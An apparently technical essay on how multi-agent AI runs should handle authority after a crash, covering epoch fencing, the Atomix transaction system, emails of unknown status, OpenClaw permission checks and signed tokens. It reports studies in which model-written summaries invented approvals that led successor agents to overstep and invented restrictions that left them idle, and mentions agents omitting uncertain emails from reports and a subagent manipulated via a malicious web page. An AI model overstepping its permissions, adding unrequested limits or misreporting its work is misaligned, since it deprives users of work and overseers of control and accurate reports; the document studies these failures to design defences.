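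### Holding an email until earlier work is finished

A system can reduce the number of emails that may or may not have been sent by sending them as late as possible. *Atomix*, which groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, uses epoch numbers to do this. Its epochs order transactions and do not identify which process is in charge.

Each resource has a frontier, a number that never goes down. The orchestrator raises the frontier of a resource to e only when every transaction that touches the resource and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted. After a transaction's last tool call, the orchestrator seals it, so that nobody can add anything to it. A sealed transaction T can commit only if

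frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change,

where e(T) is the highest epoch number among T's reads and effects.

Suppose transaction 12 updates a branch and emails a customer about the change while transaction 11 is still working on the same branch. The branch's frontier is 11, so transaction 12 waits, and the agent gets a message that the email is queued. When transaction 11 commits or aborts, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 12. If transaction 11 has changed something that transaction 12 read, transaction 12 aborts and restarts, and Atomix discards the email. Otherwise the email goes out. Unlike a fence, which rejects older work once newer work has arrived, Atomix makes newer work wait for older work to end.

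Irreversible effects have to wait in this way, as do effects that are easy to postpone, such as writes to local files. Atomix carries out reversible effects, such as a hotel booking, immediately and cancels them if the transaction aborts.

After a restart, the two uses of epochs would complement each other. A fence would stop a stale subagent from adding work under an old number, so run 8 would have to handle only transactions that the resources had already accepted. Without the fence, run 8 could never verify that it was safe to raise the frontier. Mohammadi and colleagues, who built Atomix, did not test this combination.

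They did test recovery from failed tool calls, using GPT-4.1 on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, and six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is one task out of 30, and a larger comparison with fewer faults also found no significant difference between them.

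The two leading methods differed much more on emails. In 500 trials, a workflow that included an email had to abort, for example because a tool failed or the agent had read outdated data. Atomix sent none of these emails, while checkpoint replay sent 200. In 500 matching trials where the email was valid, both methods sent every email. Two older techniques also held back every invalid email, but they need more code for each tool. Atomix relies on developers to label each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent.

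The prototype runs in a single process, and only unit tests cover its protection against duplicates after a crash. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that effects happen exactly once across crashes. If the process dies just after it releases an email, the next run still can't determine whether the email was sent.

### An email that may have been sent

Suppose C was emailing 40 customers when run 7 crashed, and run 8 has now raised the gateway's mark. The gateway's records show that the provider confirmed 25 emails. Another 14 never got past the gateway. The gateway forwarded the remaining email, addressed to a customer called Dana, but never received a reply from the provider.

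Run 8 can mark the 25 as done and send the 14 under its own epoch number. Dana's email may have been sent, still be on its way, or have been lost. If a manager approved 40 emails in total, run 8 should count Dana's as used, which leaves 14.

The simplest solution is to resend the stored request with its original idempotency key, if the provider accepts keys and still has this one on record. Dana then gets one email, whichever of the three things happened.

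If the provider doesn't accept keys, run 8 can search the provider's list of sent emails. A match shows that the email was sent, but a missing email is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the list may lag or the request may still be in transit. The program should search by Dana's address and the stored identifier, because a model that searched for the subject line it would have written could miss C's version.

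Revoking a credential can make a failed search conclusive. Suppose run 7's emails used their own key to the provider's service, and run 8 revokes that key at noon. If the provider checks the key whenever it accepts an email, it accepts nothing more from run 7 after noon. If every accepted email also appears in the list within two minutes, run 8 can search at 12:02 and know that any missing email has not gone out and never will. The revocation is the fence and the list is the service's confirmation, which together make up the proof that Zhu and Wang require. The revocation also limits how long a request can be delayed and still be accepted, a limit that a checking agent otherwise lacks. This all depends on how the provider handles keys and updates its list, and Li notes that few services document a limit on how long a request can take.

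If run 8 can't determine whether Dana's email went out, it must risk either a duplicate or an omission. Let p be the probability that the email went out, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of a missing email. Resending then costs pD on average, and not resending costs (1 − p)M. Suppose p = 0.8 and M = $20. If a duplicate of a plain notice costs $1, resending costs $0.80 on average and not resending costs $4. If each copy contains a new $50 voucher, resending costs $40, so run 8 should not resend. The notice can also include a line stating that it replaces any earlier copy, which makes a duplicate less confusing.

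For anything more serious than a notice, a person should decide, perhaps after asking Dana. Until then, the gateway should block any new email to Dana from this mailing, because the model may otherwise write one under a new identifier. The message to the model should state that the outcome is unknown and that a person has to decide. It shouldn't promise an automatic check, given how GPT-6 Sol reacted to such a promise. If nobody can find out what happened, the program should list Dana's email as uncertain in the job's final report, since the agent will probably leave it out.

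## What authority a subagent of an earlier run still has

When the repository refuses a push from subagent A, A has usually done nothing wrong. It is still building the login page that the orchestrator assigned to it in run 7. The repository refuses the push only because run 8 now has authority over that work. An epoch number records who holds authority over some work, not how well anyone has used it.

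The fence protects only the resources that check the number. Subagent A can still run up a bill for model calls, occupy a test server or write to a service that has no fence. So a team has to decide how much authority A keeps after run 7 ends.

Subagent A got its task from run 7's orchestrator, and the job's permission to push code and email customers came from the user who set it up. The crash removed the orchestrator, but the user has not withdrawn that permission. Run 8 can assign the task again, but it can't renew the permission on the user's behalf.

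### Three positions on lapsed authority

Suppose the user goes to bed at 23:00 and will be back at 07:00. Run 7 crashes at 01:00, and a supervising program starts run 8 a minute later. B is ten minutes from finishing five hours of tests, and C has sent 25 of its 40 emails.

**Authority ends with the run.** All three subagents must stop at 01:00, whatever they are doing. This is the easiest rule to enforce, because a fence or a revoked key applies it to every subagent at once, without a message to the subagents or a list of them. It also works well when the user is away, since run 8 can start replacements immediately under the permission the user gave for the job. The drawback is repeated work. B loses five hours of testing to save ten minutes, and the rename that A was halfway through stays broken until somebody finishes it.

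**Authority lasts until somebody revokes it.** The argument for this rule is that the user still wants the work done after a process crashes. OpenClaw follows it when a parent agent finishes, pauses or times out normally, and lets the subagents continue. But authority may go unrevoked because nobody knows the subagent is running. The user is asleep, and run 8 can only revoke the authority of subagents it knows about, which may not include one that started after the last checkpoint. If run 8 has dropped the login page, A can keep working on it for six hours. *Always-On Agents* describes the same problem with stored credentials, which can grant access long after the user meant them to lapse. An expiry time limits the problem but may cut off a slow subagent that is doing useful work.

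**Authority must be confirmed again.** Each subagent pauses after the restart until someone tells it to continue. If only the user can confirm, everything waits until 07:00, which defeats the purpose of an overnight job. Letting run 8 confirm shortens the wait to seconds or minutes, but run 8 then needs an accurate account of what the user allowed.

A model's own notes are a doubtful source for what authority a subagent still has. When an agent's conversation gets too long, the program running it commonly replaces most of the history with a summary that the model writes, and the next instance works from that summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared such summaries from two open-weight models with a record of the permissions each simulated task gave. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries stated an approval that the record didn't support. AI models confirmed these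 errors but checked only summaries that a rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

The false approvals are rare, but they affect what the successor instance does. Chu reran the successor from the same starting point with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler, and unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu chose this comparison after seeing data. The successor still took some unauthorized actions after the false sentences were removed, so it can also overstep without them.

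Summaries also contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases for the two models. Overnight, a successor may sit idle until morning waiting for approval it doesn't need, though Chu found only fragile evidence that invented restrictions change behaviour. They came partly from the original prompt, which included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one explaining where requirements come from, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on held-out tasks, and the models requested the approvals they did need about as often as before.

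The third position therefore works best if run 8 confirms only the task and ordinary code looks up the user's permission in a record outside the checkpoint. Nobody has to wake the user unless the record lacks the answer. B's tests touch nothing outside their sandbox, so B can reasonably continue up to a time limit and deliver its report for run 8 to adopt or reject. C's next email can't be recalled, so C should wait for both checks.

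A user can settle much of this before leaving by recording that tests may continue for up to six hours after a restart and that no email may go out until the new run has confirmed the mailing. Such rules take little effort to write and cover the common cases, though not everything that can come up overnight.

### How OpenClaw checks the operator's permissions

OpenClaw implements this check. Its Gateway saves each subagent's record with evidence of which operator authorized the work. The evidence contains no credentials and can't authorize anything by itself. After a restart, the Gateway uses it to look up the operator's current permissions before letting the agent that requested the work continue. It checks the operator's profile and role, the authentication policy, the device's identity and the access grant. The original limits on the work still apply, so an old job gains no authority if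 the operator has since been promoted.

Suppose an employee starts a job on Friday and loses access to the repository on Saturday, and the Gateway restarts on Sunday. The saved conversation still contains instructions that were valid on Friday, but the Gateway finds that the access grant is gone. It keeps the interrupted result for inspection and doesn't continue the work. It never falls back on system authority to finish the job. Somebody with current permission has to start a new turn.

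After a crash, a subagent should not fall back on the Gateway's own authority, which is broad because the Gateway has to be able to run anybody's agents. The fallback would let the job finish without bothering anyone, but it could also turn an employee's limited permission into a much broader one. Any agent that a subagent starts likewise inherits the operator's evidence and can't widen its scope.

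The Gateway treats a failure to check differently from a negative answer. If the access policy is temporarily unavailable, the Gateway can try again later, so a short outage at 01:00 needn't hold up an absent user's job until 07:00. If an old record has no saved evidence, the Gateway records once that it can't deliver the result and stops trying.

The Gateway will still refuse some legitimate work. Where operators connect with a shared password or token, it requires the same generation of that secret as before the restart, so a routine password change followed by a restart stops their work until somebody renews it. The check can also pass work the operator no longer wants, because it only establishes that the operator could still authorize it. A user who no longer wants the login page but has kept their role has to stop the job explicitly.

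### What a refused subagent should do

If a subagent's request is refused for an outdated epoch, resending it will always fail, because the high-water mark never falls. Most other errors a subagent meets, such as a full disk or a failed login, may go away. The following four rules are a proposal for what the subagent should do instead of retrying.

Once a resource refuses a request from subagent A, A should stop acting everywhere. The refusal is evidence that a newer run exists, which puts all of A's instructions in doubt, including those for services without a fence. A can do the most harm at those services because nothing else will stop it there. A should not clean up either, because the newer run may already be using, for example, a test server that A created.

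If A is partway through a change to an unfenced system, such as moving files between two folders, stopping leaves the files split between them. Finishing might be better, but A can't tell whether run 8 has already begun to repair the damage. A should leave the files alone and describe exactly how far it got.

Subagent A should keep its work. The patch, the logs and the versions of the files it used take up little space, and run 8 may adopt them. They also help show what happened if the outcome of an earlier request is unclear. The program around A should copy this material out of the sandbox promptly, because run 8 may destroy the sandbox when it takes over.

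Subagent A should report once, to the inbox that accepts results from any epoch, because the orchestrator that was waiting for it no longer exists. The most useful things to include are those that run 8 can't find in its checkpoint: A's unanswered requests, the helpers it started, and the resources it created. If A has reason to think the refusal is a mistake, it should explain why in the report.

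Finally, A should not obtain a current number for itself after its push fails. If it borrowed run 8's number, it could keep carrying out run 7's plan under run 8's authority. Asking the issuer for a 9 would be worse, because the issuer would treat A as a new orchestrator and the resources would start refusing run 8's requests, halting the whole job.

A's program should still read the current number, which is harmless. If the issuer's record still shows 7, the repository's mark must be wrong, and the program should include this in its report. Without this check, one resource with a corrupted mark could make every healthy subagent stop. Even when the mark is wrong, the subagents should wait rather than work around the fault, because a needless delay is less harmful than the data loss that a stale subagent could cause by continuing.

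### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should treat instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models and is used in training them. It distinguishes three main types of principal, the parties Claude acts for: Anthropic, operators (developers who build on its platform) and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the company's Model Spec as a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

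The orchestrators of runs 7 and 8 act for the same user through the same developer's program, so their instructions have the same rank, and ranking by source doesn't settle which run a subagent should follow. The developer has to supply the rule that the later run takes precedence, for example by telling each subagent at the start to stop, save and report if it gets a refusal for an outdated run.

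Other parts of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on October 29, 2026, apply more directly to a refused subagent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Among the changes Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* is a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so A may not pass its rejected push to a helper whose credential still works. The model should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should flag decisions it disagrees with, which fits a subagent that stops first and objects in its report.

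According to another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, about absent users, a model may help people think a choice through but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. Even if run 8 correctly predicts that the user would approve a second mailing, it doesn't have approval to send one.

Under the revised document, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. A takeover can easily look like a simulation because the same task appears twice and tools reject requests that worked an hour ago. However, OpenAI moved the broader principle of controlling and communicating side effects down to the user level, so users can now override it. If a user told run 7 that it didn't need to report side effects, run 8 needs a record of that choice and its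 scope.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A team shouldn't rely on a model to stop on its own when code can stop it. The program around A can respond to the refusal by withdrawing every tool except those for saving files and sending the report.

### When the wrong process has the highest number

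Fencing gives authority to the run with the newest number, even if that run shouldn't have it. Suppose run 8 is healthy and halfway through the night's work when a developer, investigating a bug, copies last week's checkpoint to a laptop and starts it there. The copy's settings still contain the real issuer's address, so it takes number 9, as any restarted orchestrator would, and installs it at every resource. From then on, the repository and the mail gateway refuse requests from run 8, while the copy has full access to both and is following a week-old plan.

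The issuer gives the next number to the first process that supplies the current epoch. Any process that can read the issuer's row can do this, so a process that should not be in charge can get the next number without any component breaking the rules.

A supervising program can make the same mistake automatically. If a network fault stops run 8's heartbeats from reaching it, it may start an unnecessary run 9. Two supervisors that can't reach each other may then keep replacing each other's runs, with 10, 11 and 12, and each new run may interrupt the previous one before it has dispatched any work.

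The right to raise the epoch number should therefore be separate from the right to use it. Subagents never need to raise it, and neither does the model inside the orchestrator. A supervising program raises it using its own account, which test copies and laptops don't have, then starts the new orchestrator and passes it the number. This would have stopped the developer's copy from raising the number, but not the supervisor that misses heartbeats.

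Raft has a precedent for that case. A server that has been removed from a Raft cluster no longer hears from the leader, so it keeps calling elections with higher and higher terms, each of which would force a working leader to step down. Ongaro and Ousterhout prevent this by having the other servers ignore vote requests if they have heard from the current leader very recently. An issuer can apply the same test and refuse to give out number 9 while run 8 is still renewing its lease with the issuer or the resources are still accepting run 8's requests.

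But a run can be alive and still need replacing, for instance if its orchestrator is stuck in a loop or carrying out a harmful plan. The test would then prevent the replacement, so a person needs a way to override it. When nobody is awake to do so, a reasonable compromise is to let the supervisor replace a silent run by itself, but require it to stop and alert someone after, say, three replacements in an hour.

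If the wrong process gets number 9, the operator has to stop it. Run 8 can't resume as before, because setting the marks back to 8 would let in both runs, including any requests from run 9 still in transit. The rightful orchestrator should take number 10 and go through the whole takeover, treating whatever run 9 did as the work of an earlier run. Its own subagents from run 8 are then stale too, even though they were working for the rightful orchestrator, but little is lost if they stopped and kept their work when the repository refused them.

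### What signed tokens add

The fencing rule assumes that whoever sends a plain epoch number is honest. If a faulty program sends 9,000, the repository sets its mark to 9,000 and refuses run 8 and the 8,991 runs after it. Once somebody has found the cause, the issuer can easily fix this by skipping to 9,001. A subagent that an attacker has manipulated through a malicious web page could send 9,000 on purpose, or could send 8 to get an old request accepted.

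A digital signature prevents both. The issuer signs the token's contents with a secret key, and the resource checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing the epoch from 7 to 8 makes the signature invalid. The issuer can also include fields such as the task, the resource, the permitted action and an expiry time, so that C's token for a mailing can't authorize a push to the repository.

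*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes a system that gives workers particularly narrow authority. Before a worker sends a request that costs money, the system issues a signed permit specifying the epoch, the exact effect, the maximum cost, the receiving service, the idempotency key, and the part of the original budget that pays for it. The gateway checks the permit before it first accepts the request. The models can propose work but cannot create budget or refund it to themselves.

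| What happens | Plain number with a mark | Signed token with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| A changes its 7 to an 8 | accepted | refused |
| A faulty program sends 9,000 | accepted, and locks out later runs | refused |
| C uses its mailing authority to push code | accepted | refused |
| A sends its genuine token from run 7 | refused | refused |
| Somebody copies a token from a subagent of run 8 | accepted | accepted, unless the sender must also prove who it is |
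| A mistaken process gets 9 from the issuer | accepted | accepted |
| A current subagent makes a bad change within its task | accepted | accepted |

A's token from run 7 fails in both columns because of the mark. Its signature stays valid after run 8 begins, so a resource that checked signatures but kept no mark would accept the token until it expired. The mistaken process gets through in both columns because the issuer wrongly treats it as entitled to the number and gives it a valid signature.

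Some signed tokens let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting the issuer. For example, A could give a helper a token limited to one folder and ten minutes. This keeps helpers from gaining more authority than A has, but it can't make a permission exclusive. If A gives two helpers a token to send the one remaining email, both tokens are genuine and both helpers may send it. To prevent this, the gateway has to record that one of them has used the permission, or the issuer has to assign the email to a single helper from the start.

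Signatures still require trust in the infrastructure behind them. In that budget system, the guarantees don't hold if the issuer, the gateway or the databases that record who owns which part of the budget give false information. Anyone who obtains the issuer's signing key can claim any epoch for any job, so the key should be kept where no agent can read it. That rules out the orchestrator's own machine if the orchestrator has a command line there.
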